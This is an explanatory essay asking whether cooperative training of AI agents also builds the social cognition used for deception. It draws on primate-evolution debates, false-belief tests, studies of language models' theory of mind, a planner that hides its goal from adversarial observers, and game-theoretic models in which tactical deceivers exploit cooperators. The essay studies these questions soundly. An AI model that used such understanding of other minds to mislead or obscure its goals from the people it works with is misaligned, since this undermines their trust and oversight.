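# Does training agents to cooperate also build the social cognition needed for deception?

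## The question and the ideas it rests on

Social cognition is the set of abilities an agent uses to perceive, predict and influence other agents. People use these abilities when they share work, teach, bargain and cheat. Researchers in artificial intelligence now train software agents to cooperate with each other and with people, and an agent that can predict its partner will often cooperate better than one that cannot. It is an open question whether such training also makes the agent better at deceiving. Biologists have long disagreed about a related question, whether primate intelligence grew mainly out of rivalry or collaboration.

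Training agents to cooperate might also build the social cognition needed for deception, because both can depend on understanding what others think. Someone helping a friend find a lost key benefits from knowing where the friend thinks it is and how the friend will interpret a nod towards the door. Someone trying to keep the key hidden needs the same knowledge. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in a course on cooperation among AI systems, classes the ability to reason about other minds as dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. But cooperative training may not build this ability. Two agents that practise together for long enough may settle into a routine that works, like neighbours who always pass each other on the left, without either needing any idea of what the other thinks.

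### Theory of mind and how to test for it

The question centres on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a paper about a chimpanzee named Sarah. They called it a theory because nobody can see these states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. The ability is useful in social situations because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it lets people anticipate, before they act, how others will react.

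Beliefs can nest, and the depth of nesting is the order of theory of mind. "She believes the shop is open" is a first-order attribution, and "She believes that I believe the shop is open" is second-order. An agent at order zero has no model of other minds, though it may still respond to what others do. Premack and Woodruff thought about four levels of nesting were enough to make people uncomfortable.

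Bloom and German (2000) explain why asking about a person with a false belief is a better test of whether a child has even a first-order theory of mind than asking about a person whose beliefs are true. If the beliefs are true, the child can answer correctly by reporting how things are. Predicting the mistake that follows from a false belief requires understanding that people act on what they believe, even when it is wrong.

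Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, built a test on this idea. Children watched a story character put an object in one place and leave. The object was then moved to a second place, and the children had to show where the character would look for it on returning. None of the three-to-four-year-olds chose the original place in both of the stories they saw, but 57% of four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of six-to-nine-year-olds did.

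*Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) introduced the version that became standard. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. Two control questions check that the child knows where the marble really is and remembers where it was at the beginning. All 61 children answered both correctly. On the question about Sally's belief, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was.

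Failing this test does not prove much by itself. Bloom and German note that the task is hard even for children who understand that beliefs can be false, because they have to keep track of what two characters do. The test also measures only whether a child can work out Sally's belief, not what the child would do with that knowledge, because the child is watching a story and has nothing to gain from her mistake.

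### Deception and manipulation

Deception means causing a false belief in another agent to one's own advantage. The traditional philosophical definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), doesn't require an advantage, but does require that the deceiver cause the false belief intentionally. The entry also describes a dispute over whether people can deceive by accident. The definition used here leaves out intention, which helps when the agents are animals or programs, whose intentions are hard to establish. But under it, a harmless fly with wasp-like stripes also counts as a deceiver, though it needs no theory of mind.

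The deception at issue here draws on a model of the victim. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) state in *Understanding Large Language Models* that an agent must understand that others can hold false beliefs in order to induce one on purpose.

Deceiving is also different from lying. A lie requires a statement and is still a lie if nobody believes it, whereas deception requires that someone be misled but can happen without words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example, which goes back to Kant, of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A true statement can also deceive. In another of the entry's examples, a woman has had a date with her former boyfriend. The next day, her current boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers truthfully that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which suggests that she hasn't.

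Manipulation is a broader category still, covering ways of steering another agent's beliefs, choices or learning that bypass or work against that agent's interests, with or without a false statement. For example, a player who repeatedly cooperates only after the other gives way may teach the other to give way every time, even if neither player believes anything false.

### Games and learning agents

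Whether a player gains by misleading another depends on how their interests relate. In a fully cooperative game all players receive the same reward, so a player who misleads a partner usually lowers its own reward too. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie in between, and the best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Each player therefore has a reason to promise to cooperate, even when planning to defect.

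Many artificial agents learn such games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. In self-play, the program practises with or against copies of itself.

A language model is trained differently, first to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. As Keller and Eisenmann describe, developers then train it further to follow instructions and to produce the kind of answer that human raters prefer. A reinforcement-learning agent that starts from nothing can learn about other players only from the games it plays, but a language model has already been trained on many accounts of people trusting and fooling one another before anyone trains it to cooperate. This makes it much harder to tell what the cooperative training added.

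It is also hard to say what a language model's score on a false-belief test means. Keller and Eisenmann discuss an older model, GPT-3.5, that passed a test about a mislabelled bag of popcorn but failed when the bag was transparent and the character could see what was in it. Later work found that many such errors disappeared once the story said that people can see inside a transparent bag, so the problem was partly that the model hadn't inferred this on its own.

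### One estimate, two uses

A made-up example shows how the same knowledge can serve opposite ends. Agent A sees which of two boxes holds a prize. Agent B doesn't, but B will open one of the boxes, and A can only point. From past rounds, A estimates that 90% of the time, B opens the box A points to. If they share the prize, A should point to the box that holds it, and the pair succeeds 90% of the time. If A instead gains when B misses, A should use the same knowledge of B to point to the empty box, and A again succeeds 90% of the time.

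An agent that has learned only the habit "point at the prize" does exactly as well as A while the reward is shared, so scores alone can't distinguish the two. When the scoring changes, this agent keeps pointing B to the prize because it has no estimate of B to reuse. The two agents would also behave differently with a contrary partner. If, 90% of the time, B opened the box it was not pointed to, A would point at the empty box to help, while the other agent would still point at the prize.

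The example overstates how well deception works because it holds B's strategy fixed. Once B knows that their interests conflict, it can ignore A and choose a box at random, and then A wins half the time wherever it points. Deception keeps working only if the victim has some reason to keep listening. Suppose A and B share the prize in four rounds out of five, and B cannot tell which rounds those are. B finds the prize 80% of the time by always following A, compared with 50% by guessing, so B is right to follow even though A deceives it in every remaining round.

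Premack and Woodruff set up something close to this with four young chimpanzees. The animal knew which of two containers held food but could not reach either. A trainer used the animal's behaviour to choose a container. If the choice was right, a benevolent trainer gave the animal the food, while a selfish trainer, in a different costume, kept it. When the roles were reversed, the selfish trainer always pointed to the wrong container. After nearly two years, the oldest animal both misdirected the selfish trainer and distrusted his pointing, one only misdirected him, one only distrusted his pointing, and one did neither. Premack and Woodruff used the word "lying" for convenience and said they knew too little about what the animals inferred to be sure of it. An unfinished study of four animals settles nothing, but two of them showed only one of the two abilities, either sending a false signal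 or seeing through one.

Wimmer and Perner's stories contained a similar switch. The character now meant either to deceive a rival or to inform a friend about where the object was. Children who had worked out the character's false belief also predicted, 85% of the time, that the character would send the rival to one place and the friend to the other. These children were predicting someone else's deceit, which is easier than deceiving someone themselves.

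In software, the switch from making a goal clear to hiding it can be almost trivial. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) wrote a planner for a robot with an onlooker who sees only part of what it does. The planner tracks every state of the world that fits what the onlooker has seen. It looks for a plan that leaves at most *j* possible goals open at the end if the onlooker is a teammate, or at least *k* if the onlooker is an adversary. For example, a robot that builds both chairs and tables can make its goal clear to a teammate by picking up the seat of a chair first. Picking up legs first would keep an adversary guessing for longer, because chairs and tables both have them. The same algorithm handles both cases, with changes to the test for a finished plan and to the rule that guides the search. A follow-up,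 *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), handles both kinds of onlooker at once.

This is good evidence that an agent can use a model of an observer either to cooperate with the observer or to work against it. The programmers supplied the model, though, so this is not evidence that cooperation produces one. Leaving an adversary unsure is also not deception, which requires the adversary to end up with a false belief.

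### Four links

The claim that cooperative training builds the social cognition needed for deception, and so leads to deceit, is really a chain of four claims:

1. Cooperative training builds a model of the other players. It might build only habits, as in the pointing example.
2. The model is general. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself may be able to predict those copies and nobody else. Improvement on one task through training on another goes by the name of transfer, and machine learning offers no guarantee of it.
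3. The agent can use the model to mislead. Working out what someone believes is one skill, and planning an action that will change the belief is another.
4. Something makes the agent use it that way, such as a reward for misleading, an instruction, or a goal that honesty would obstruct.

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tried to measure the gap between knowing what another agent believes and being able to mislead it. The test is again a game with two boxes, this time in a simulated room where one agent knows where the reward is and must guide or mislead the other by movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. The two agents' scores match in the cooperative version and are opposite in the competitive one. An informed agent with no model of its rival's beliefs walks towards the reward and reveals where it is. Yan and colleagues tested eleven models that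 process both images and text, and telling them to reason about the other agent's beliefs produced no reliable change in behaviour. A hybrid system with a hand-built module for tracking beliefs succeeded in every condition. The results show that reasoning about another agent's beliefs need not lead to the ability to mislead it. However, all eleven models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so we can't infer from this what the strongest systems of 2026 can do.

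The first three links concern capability, or what a system can do, while the last concerns propensity, or what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction and provides scales for 28 propensities, including separate scales for cooperativeness, competitiveness and Machiavellianism. An agent can be both highly cooperative and highly competitive, as good players of team sports are. Separate scales do not prove that the traits vary separately in machines, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent that scores high on cooperation would score low on scheming. The distinction is also useful in practice, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that adding measures of propensity to measures of capability improved predictions of how AI systems perform.

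Training could easily make an agent more able to deceive but less inclined to. If an agent never deceives anyone in a cooperative game, it may be unable to, or it may just have had no reason to. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the incentives. The cleanest design would train one group of agents to cooperate, train a second group for just as long on tasks that need no partner, and then reward both groups for misleading someone new. If the cooperators deceive better, or learn to deceive faster, then cooperative training built abilities that are useful for deception. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for grant proposals, asks for causal work of this general kind, on which features of an agent's training give rise to which capabilities.

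## Two accounts of why social cognition evolved

Nobody can run that experiment on evolving primates, because it would take millions of years. Biologists instead look at what monkeys, apes and people can do now and infer which pressures could have produced those abilities. One tradition holds that the main pressure was rivalry between members of the same group, so deceiving others is part of what social cognition is for. Another holds that what is distinctive in human social cognition evolved as people worked together, shared the care of children and learned from each other, and that people could then use their understanding of other minds to deceive as well.

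### The Machiavellian account

Before the 1980s, most biologists assumed that intelligence evolved for dealing with the physical world, such as finding food, remembering safe places and noticing danger. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) describes a few who disagreed. In 1953, Michael Chance and Allan Mead, impressed by the manoeuvring of male baboons, suggested that social challenges might select for intelligence. In the 1960s, Alison Jolly was studying lemurs, which lived in highly social groups but seemed inept with objects. She proposed that primates had become clever by living in complex societies, reversing the usual view that their cleverness came first.

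Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, reached the same idea from a different puzzle and credited Jolly in a postscript. Apes can solve laboratory problems that take real reasoning, but they seem to have little use for it in the wild. Humphrey spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and saw them do little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use tools, but they learn the techniques by trial and error or by copying. Selection tends to trim abilities that an animal doesn't need, so apes must need their intelligence for something. Humphrey proposed that they need it to deal with each other.

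Dealing with other animals is hard in the way that chess is hard, because they react. An animal that wants to change another's behaviour has to plan for several possible replies and revise the plan as the replies come in. Humphrey argued that intelligence might keep growing because an animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community. If some animals inherit a trait that helps them outwit the rest, and they leave more offspring as a result, the trait spreads until most of the group has it. It then gives no animal an advantage, since everyone's rivals are just as clever, but a further improvement would. Humphrey called this a ratchet, and later writers call it an arms race. Finding food doesn't create the same race, because nuts don't become harder to crack as apes become cleverer. The race ends when the drawbacks of greater cleverness outweigh the benefits. Humphrey guessed that the limit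 was time, since an animal that socialises all morning must get twice as much done in the afternoon.

The name "Machiavellian intelligence" came later. In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), Frans de Waal used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees choose their allies. These choices matter a great deal to chimpanzees because those in the middle of the hierarchy can decide who holds the top rank by giving or withholding support (Whiten and Erdal, 2012, *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*). Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten then reprinted the older papers alongside new studies in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988).

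*Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On* (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018) describes the Machiavellian intelligence idea as a combination of three claims: animals in complex societies have evolved ways to cope with that complexity, social complexity selects for general intelligence, and it selects for social cognition in particular. Byrne and Whiten called deception "a particularly sensitive yardstick" for how much Machiavellian intelligence a species has. In one of their examples, a young monkey sees an adult with good food and screams. Its mother rushes over and drives the adult away, leaving the food to the youngster.

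The account explains well why intelligence might exceed practical needs and keep growing, but it has been much harder to test. Humphrey recognised that it predicts cleverer animals in more complex societies, and he named two possible exceptions. Wolves may be too social for their intelligence, and orangutans may be too intelligent for their social lives. Three decades after the book, Byrne wrote that clear supporting evidence had been hard to find, and that group size does not predict which species can represent other minds. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* adds that most of the evidence is correlational, and that companions can make life easier to predict as well as harder, because an animal can use information that others produce.

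### Accounts that begin with cooperation

Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *Cooperation and human cognition*, named their hypothesis after Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who argued that children's thinking develops through their interactions with other people. The hypothesis centers on shared intentionality, the ability and desire to join others in activities with shared goals and intentions. They consider an activity cooperative in the strict sense only if the partners commit to a joint goal, take complementary roles and help each other with those roles when necessary. They doubt that chimpanzees hunting monkeys meet this standard, because each chimpanzee may just take the best position still free, so that the group surrounds the prey without a common plan.

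On their account, cooperation builds theory of mind in steps. First, an infant and an adult attend to the same toy, each aware that the other is too. While they share attention, the infant can notice that the adult sees or feels something different about the toy, and so begins to grasp that people have perspectives. Following someone's gaze isn't enough, because it shows only that people look at different things, not that they can see the same thing differently. Then, over several years of conversation, misunderstandings and requests to explain repeatedly show the child that other people know different things, and the child comes to understand false beliefs.

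This bold claim matters here because deliberately planting a false belief takes the same understanding. If Moll and Tomasello are right, children can develop that understanding largely through cooperation.

A second group of researchers traces social cognition to child care. In *Meet the Alloparents*, Hrdy (2009) asks why competition between groups would have made humans so good at reading minds but not the ancestors of chimpanzees, which are also aggressive and hostile to strangers. Hrdy's explanation is that human ancestors began to share the work of raising children. A chimpanzee mother holds her infant almost constantly for its first six months, whereas mothers in every recorded hunter-gatherer society let other people hold their newborns. An infant with several carers has to work out who is willing to help and what might win them over. Hrdy argues that the infants who did this best were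 the best fed, and that shared care came before large brains.

*Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* (Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik, 2009) compares primates that share child care to primates that don't. Marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys, share it extensively. They do better on social tasks than related monkeys that share care less, but worse on non-social ones. Burkart and colleagues think the likely reason is motivation rather than greater ability: animals make better use of the abilities they have when they tolerate and watch each other.

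They argue that human ancestors already had an ape's understanding of other minds, which apes use mainly against competitors, when they took up shared care. Once these ancestors also wanted to help, they could use the same understanding to teach and inform. The evidence for this history is indirect. In *Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding in primates?*, Burkart and van Schaik (2010) said that systematic evidence of a link between shared care and cognitive performance was missing. In *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, Hrdy and Burkart (2020) call their own reconstruction "inevitably speculative".

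Other researchers emphasise culture and niche construction, the process by which organisms change the environment that then selects among their descendants. A drier or less predictable climate affects many species, yet only one lineage developed human cognition and cooperation. Sterelny concludes in *Social Intelligence, Human Intelligence and Niche Construction* that outside changes cannot explain this difference, and that our ancestors were adapting to conditions that earlier generations had made. These conditions include information, and *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes reading, mathematics and humans' sophisticated grasp of mental states as skills that develop in surroundings people have organised for learning. The starting point could have been a mind much like a chimpanzee's, with small changes to tolerance, attention and memory.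 On this view, children learn much of their theory of mind from their culture, somewhat as they learn to read.

Whiten and Erdal combine most of these ideas, arguing that cooperation, equality, mind-reading, language and culture strengthened one another. For example, mind-reading helps people teach, and culture supplies words such as "belief". Cooperation also gives people a reason to let others read their minds instead of hiding what they think. Whiten and Erdal draw on an earlier survey of 24 foraging societies, all but one of which shared food, particularly meat, across the whole band.

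This account also includes an arms race. Some individuals became better at gaining power while others became better at uniting against them. Eventually trying to dominate was no longer worth it, and the group became egalitarian. Both sides used Machiavellian skill, and their competition made the society more cooperative.

### How far they disagree

Whiten, who had co-edited *Machiavellian Intelligence*, also helped to write one of the cooperative accounts. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the Machiavellian hypothesis covers more than competition, though Hopper and colleagues say the opposite is a common misconception. Byrne points out that Machiavelli advised princes to be kind, generous and cooperative for as long as it benefited them. In Byrne's description, an individual succeeds by balancing cooperation and competition. Making friends, grooming them and making up after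 a fight all count as Machiavellian intelligence, as does deceit. The ultimate benefit goes to the animal or its kin, but the means may be altruistic.

Humphrey had already given cooperation a large part, proposing that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together". He also thought the comparison with chess left out sympathy, the tendency to adopt another's goals partly as one's own. Moll and Tomasello, in turn, accept that competition mainly drove primate cognition in general, and credit cooperation only with what is unique to humans. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) used simulations to show that cooperation can even start an arms race.

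The more useful disagreement for the question about training is a difference in emphasis between two cooperative accounts. Moll and Tomasello argue that shared activity creates a new way of representing other people's perspectives. Burkart and colleagues say that apes can grasp mental states but lack the motivation to share them. In their account, cooperation first changed what our ancestors did with an ability they already had, and sharing mental states then led to new abilities, including language. In the terms used for AI systems, Moll and Tomasello describe a gain in capability, while Burkart and colleagues describe a change in propensity that later led to new capabilities.

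### What they predict about deception

If social cognition evolved partly for outwitting rivals, the species with the most developed social cognition should also deceive in the most varied and flexible ways. Species that get better at choosing allies should also tend to get better at misleading competitors. Where nobody gains by outwitting others, one source of pressure for better social cognition is missing.

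But Byrne points out that deceptive tactics differ between individuals of the same species, so the animals probably don't inherit them. Most recorded cases could have begun with a lucky coincidence. The young monkey may once have screamed in real fear, noticed that the adult left its food behind, and tried screaming again. Learning this way takes a good memory, quickness, and plenty of knowledge about who will defend whom, but no theory of mind. Selection could then have produced fast social learners that discovered for themselves that deceit works.

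On the cooperative accounts, deception is a later use of abilities that evolved for cooperation. These accounts predict that children will share attention and inform others before they can deceive by reasoning about beliefs. Experience that improves children's understanding of false beliefs should also make them more capable of such deception, even if the experience was cooperative.

This suggests a limit on how common deceit can become, though it doesn't imply that cooperators will be honest. Burkart and colleagues cite an argument by the biologist Amotz Zahavi that language would disappear if cheaters predominated, presumably because nobody would gain by listening. The box-pointing game has the same limit, since B keeps following A only because A is usually honest.

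The cooperative-breeding account also makes cooperation hard to separate from manipulation. Hrdy and Burkart describe infants as ingratiating themselves with carers, doing whatever raises their chance of being chosen for attention and food. They suggest that even body fat came to serve this purpose, by advertising an infant's health to a mother deciding how much to invest in it. Human newborns are about 10–14% fat, compared with 3–4% for chimpanzees. A hungry baby who smiles at an aunt isn't deceiving her, but their interests only partly coincide, and a manipulator also needs to know how to win people over.

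If rivalry builds a model of other minds, artificial agents that always share a reward may never develop much of one. If Moll and Tomasello's mechanism works in machines, cooperation alone could produce the understanding that deception requires, so their account may be the more worrying one for someone training agents. On Burkart and colleagues' account, cooperative training might mainly change how an agent uses abilities it acquired elsewhere. That possibility seems most relevant to language models, which have already learned a great deal before such training.

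### Why an ability's origin doesn't fix its uses

An ability that spread through selection because it helped with one task can also be used for others. All sides of this debate rely on that fact. In Burkart and colleagues' account, an ability that apes use in competition became the basis of teaching. Byrne thinks that apes can pass some non-verbal tests of theory of mind because they are good at breaking down complicated actions into parts, a skill that Byrne links to learning how to get and prepare food. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, proposes that people use faculties that evolved for physical problems and social coordination to think about abstract subjects. Humphrey suggests that farming may have begun when people treated plants as partners in a social exchange, giving them care and responding to how they grew.

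An ability's origin can still affect when and how well an animal uses it. Moll and Tomasello report that chimpanzees are much better at using what others see when competing for food than when a helpful human points to the food. Humphrey suspected that people apply social habits of thought where they don't belong, like the gambler who keeps betting on red as if the roulette wheel would eventually give in. Knowing what an ability evolved for may therefore help predict how easily it will transfer to a new use, but it doesn't show that the ability can't transfer.

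### From natural selection to training

Even if biologists settled this dispute, we would still need a separate argument to show that rewarding artificial agents for cooperation has the same effects. Natural selection changes a population, because animals that do well leave more descendants who inherit what helped, whereas reward changes an individual learner. Hrdy and Burkart describe both processes in human infants. Each infant repeats the sounds that bring a carer closer, and over generations the infants who are best at this survive more often.

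They cite an experiment on marmoset twins that isolates the effect of learning. Researchers separated each twin from its parents for 40 minutes a day during the twins' first two months and played it recordings of parental calls. One twin heard consistent responses to its own calls, while the other heard less consistent ones. The twin that heard consistent responses developed adult-sounding calls sooner, a difference that feedback produced within a few weeks and without selection.

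Training an agent by reward looks more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. But a marmoset is born with a brain that selection has already shaped, whereas many artificial agents start from random settings. Training has to do for these agents what evolution and learning together do for a marmoset, and neither process is a reliable guide to the result.

The incentives differ too, because animals rarely have identical interests, even when they cooperate closely. Hrdy notes that some dominant female meerkats and marmosets, which rely on helpers to raise their young, kill their own daughters' offspring. The history of human cooperation is therefore much better evidence about mixed-motive games than about fully cooperative ones.

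The same pressure can also have different effects depending on which abilities are already present. Marmosets and human ancestors both came to share child care, but only the human line developed language. Burkart and colleagues attribute this to the ape-level abilities that human ancestors already had. Cooperative training might likewise affect a small network trained from scratch differently from a large language model.

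Humphrey's arms race requires rivals who keep improving. Self-play can provide them, but a partner with a fixed strategy never improves. If the copies in self-play share one reward, each may have to keep adjusting as the other learns, but neither gains by outwitting the other.

We also can't reason about a trained network as Humphrey did about apes. He argued that apes would not have kept intelligence with such drawbacks unless they needed it. Brains use a lot of energy, and scheming takes time that an animal could spend feeding. Training usually doesn't penalize unneeded abilities to a comparable degree, so a network might keep an ability that does nothing for its current reward, particularly if it acquired that ability in earlier training.

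Human evolution also happened only once, with shared care, hunting, language and larger brains all affecting each other, so nobody can remove one of them and see what changes. Researchers can train artificial agents many times and vary one condition at a time. In simple games, they can also work out when modeling a partner helps an agent and when a fixed routine is enough.

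## Formal models of which games favour mind-reading and deceit

In an evolutionary game model, researchers list some strategies, work out what each earns against the others, and let the more successful ones become more common. The same equations can describe genes spreading through a species or players copying whoever is doing better. The models show which payoffs would reward mind-reading or deceit if agents could acquire them, though not what happened to our ancestors. Anyone who designs games for training agents has to choose those payoffs.

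### Cooperation and larger networks

In the simulations by McNally and colleagues, a small neural network controlled each player. It took the player's own payoff and its opponent's payoff from the previous round as inputs, and output a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, evolution could add up to ten nodes for calculation and ten for memory. A player with none of these nodes could only cooperate every time or defect every time. Each node reduced the player's fitness, so larger networks spread only when their benefits outweighed this penalty. In each generation, 50 players all played each other repeatedly, and each run lasted 50,000 generations.

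The two games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two players share the benefit of a job that either can do, like two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each driver would rather the other dug, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. If the players meet only once, evolution leads to no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and to cooperation about 23% of the time in this version of the snowdrift game.

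In both games, selection favoured larger networks most strongly as cooperation rose above these single-round levels. If everyone defects, a player gains nothing by keeping track of the others. Once some players cooperate with those who cooperate back, a player benefits from working out who they are and remembering what they did. Many of the networks that evolved resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, but took several past rounds into account. Selection then favoured further complexity, because each of these strategies was a new one to outwit. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat-like players had this effect only when at least half of all moves were already cooperative.

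Cheats evolved along with the cooperators, including "false cooperator" networks, which cooperated at first and then switched to defection. Although cooperation favoured cleverer players, average cooperation was lower with larger networks in the prisoner's dilemma and almost unchanged in the snowdrift game. Cooperation also swung between greater extremes with larger networks in both games.

This is weaker evidence about theory of mind, because a network's size limits how complicated its behaviour can be, but a false cooperator doesn't have to represent what its opponent believes.

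Other simulations also suggest that a mixture of motives favours larger brains. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, simulated groups that competed for food. Hunting skills increased a group's share, while self-serving tricks increased a member's share of what the group caught. Players learned both kinds of skill from each other. Storing these skills took memory, which required a brain that carried a penalty. Runaway brain growth was more likely when some skills helped the group and others helped the individual. But rivalry alone can be enough, as in an earlier model by Gavrilets and Vose that Markov and Markov describe. In that model, males learned tricks for outcompeting each other for mates, and after a long period of little change, memory and learning ability increased rapidly together.

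### When deceit pays

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, put deceit into the model explicitly. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives its partner *b*. There are three strategies:

- Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with other cooperators, but by mistake they also cooperate with open defectors a fraction *s* of the time.
- Honest defectors never cooperate and don't hide it.
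- Tactical deceivers never cooperate either, but pay a cost *d* to hide it, and succeed with probability *q*.

When hiding fails, the cooperator may still make its usual mistake. A deceiver therefore receives cooperation in a fraction *q* + (1 − *q*)*s* of its meetings with cooperators, which is the same as *q* + *s* − *qs*. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the shares of cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors in the population, their average payoffs per round are:

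- conditional cooperator: (*b* − *c*)*x* − *c*(*q* + *s* − *qs*)*y* − *csz*
- tactical deceiver: *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*)*x* − *d*
- honest defector: *bsx*

Now suppose that everyone is a conditional cooperator and a single deceiver appears. The share *x* is almost 1 and the other two are almost 0, so the cooperators earn *b* − *c* each. The deceiver does better, and its strategy spreads, if

*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*.

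If *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, cooperators earn 1. If hiding works 80% of the time, the deceiver receives cooperation in 84% of its meetings and earns 1.26 − *d*, which is more than cooperators earn if *d* is below 0.26. If hiding works only half the time, the deceiver receives cooperation in 60% of its meetings and earns 0.9 − *d*, which is less than 1 even if *d* is zero. For these values, hiding has to work at least 58% of the time for the deceiver to earn more than cooperators, even if *d* is zero.

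The payoffs also show why cooperation creates an opening for deceit, which is worthwhile only because cooperators are selective about whom they help. A deceiver earns *bq*(1 − *s*)*x* − *d* more than an honest defector. If cooperators helped everybody, *s* would be 1 and the first term would vanish, so the deceiver would lose *d* and gain nothing by hiding.

Once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, though, they have nobody left to fool and each loses *d* per round. Honest defectors, who neither gain nor lose anything, then do better and take over. So if hiding always works equally well, deceit can destroy cooperation, but it then disappears too.

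For deceit to persist, it has to work less well as it spreads. McNally and Jackson think this is likely, because cooperators who meet more deceivers get better at spotting them. In the simplest version, the success rate *q* equals 1 − *y*, so the first deceiver always succeeds and the last cooperator is never fooled by hiding. Rare deceivers now spread whenever the cost of deceit is lower than the cost of cooperation. Rare cooperators among deceivers can also spread, provided that they lose less through their mistakes than the deceivers lose by hiding. The population can then settle on a mixture. With the values above and a deceit cost of 0.2, about 68% are cooperators and 32% are deceivers, and all earn about 0.56 instead of the 1 they would earn if everyone cooperated. Cutting the cost of deceit to 0.1 raises the share of deceivers to half. If deceivers become too common, honest defectors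 can invade again and cooperation collapses.

McNally and Jackson also reported that more cooperative primate species deceive more often. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2020) reached a condition similar to McNally and Jackson's by a more general route. Their agents inherit both their preferences and their level of cleverness. Cleverness is costly, but it lets an agent deceive less clever ones about its preferences and intentions. Under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome, roughly one that wastes nothing the players could have gained, is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. McNally and Jackson's condition agrees with this when hiding always works, because it then reduces to *d* < *c*, where *c* is exactly what a player saves by not cooperating.

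*Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) uses nearly the same three strategies and finds that deceivers sometimes do better when hiding carries a larger penalty, and that better detection doesn't always help cooperators. The strategies can replace one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a handicap for one changes how common the other two are, which can end up helping the handicapped strategy.

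None of the deceivers in these models needs a theory of mind. Those in McNally and Jackson's model could simply wait until nobody is looking, and Heller and Mohlin assume that cleverness brings the ability to deceive. To learn whether a game rewards understanding other minds, we need models in which players differ in how deeply they reason about each other.

### How deep the mind-reading goes

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) built such players in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*. A zero-order player counts how often its opponent has chosen each option and expects that pattern to continue. A first-order player assumes that it faces a zero-order player, works out what that player has learned to expect, and responds accordingly. A second-order player must work out which of these two it is facing, and so on up to the fourth order.

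The players played two games. In hide-and-seek, a zero-sum game, one player wins if they choose the same place and the other wins if they don't. In the "battle of the sexes", both want to end up in the same place, but each prefers a different one. Devaine and colleagues call this game cooperative, but it isn't fully cooperative in the sense used here, since one player always does better than the other when they meet.

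In hide-and-seek, players that reasoned more deeply about their opponents beat shallower ones. Zero-order players were almost always wrong about what a first-order opponent would do next. This is already close to deception, because the first-order player's moves create the mistaken expectation that it profits from. As the population evolved, the zero-order players died out first, then the first-order ones, until only the deepest players in the model remained. But a player gained less from an opponent far below its level than from one just below, because a deeper player has to infer more from the same evidence.

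In the battle of the sexes, zero-order players died out too, but the population settled on a mixture of first- and second-order players. Two first-order players fail to coordinate with each other, while a first-order player does very well with a higher-order partner. Two second-order players can coordinate because one wrongly concludes that its partner is zero-order and the other wrongly concludes that its partner is first-order, so they behave differently enough. Reasoning beyond second order brings no further advantage. Devaine and colleagues also added simple reinforcement learners with no theory of mind, which survived only when games were very short.

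So a game in which players mostly want to coordinate can still favour theory of mind, but a shallower form of it. A deeper theory of mind also doesn't make players kinder. Devaine and colleagues note that their players would defect in the prisoner's dilemma at every order of theory of mind.

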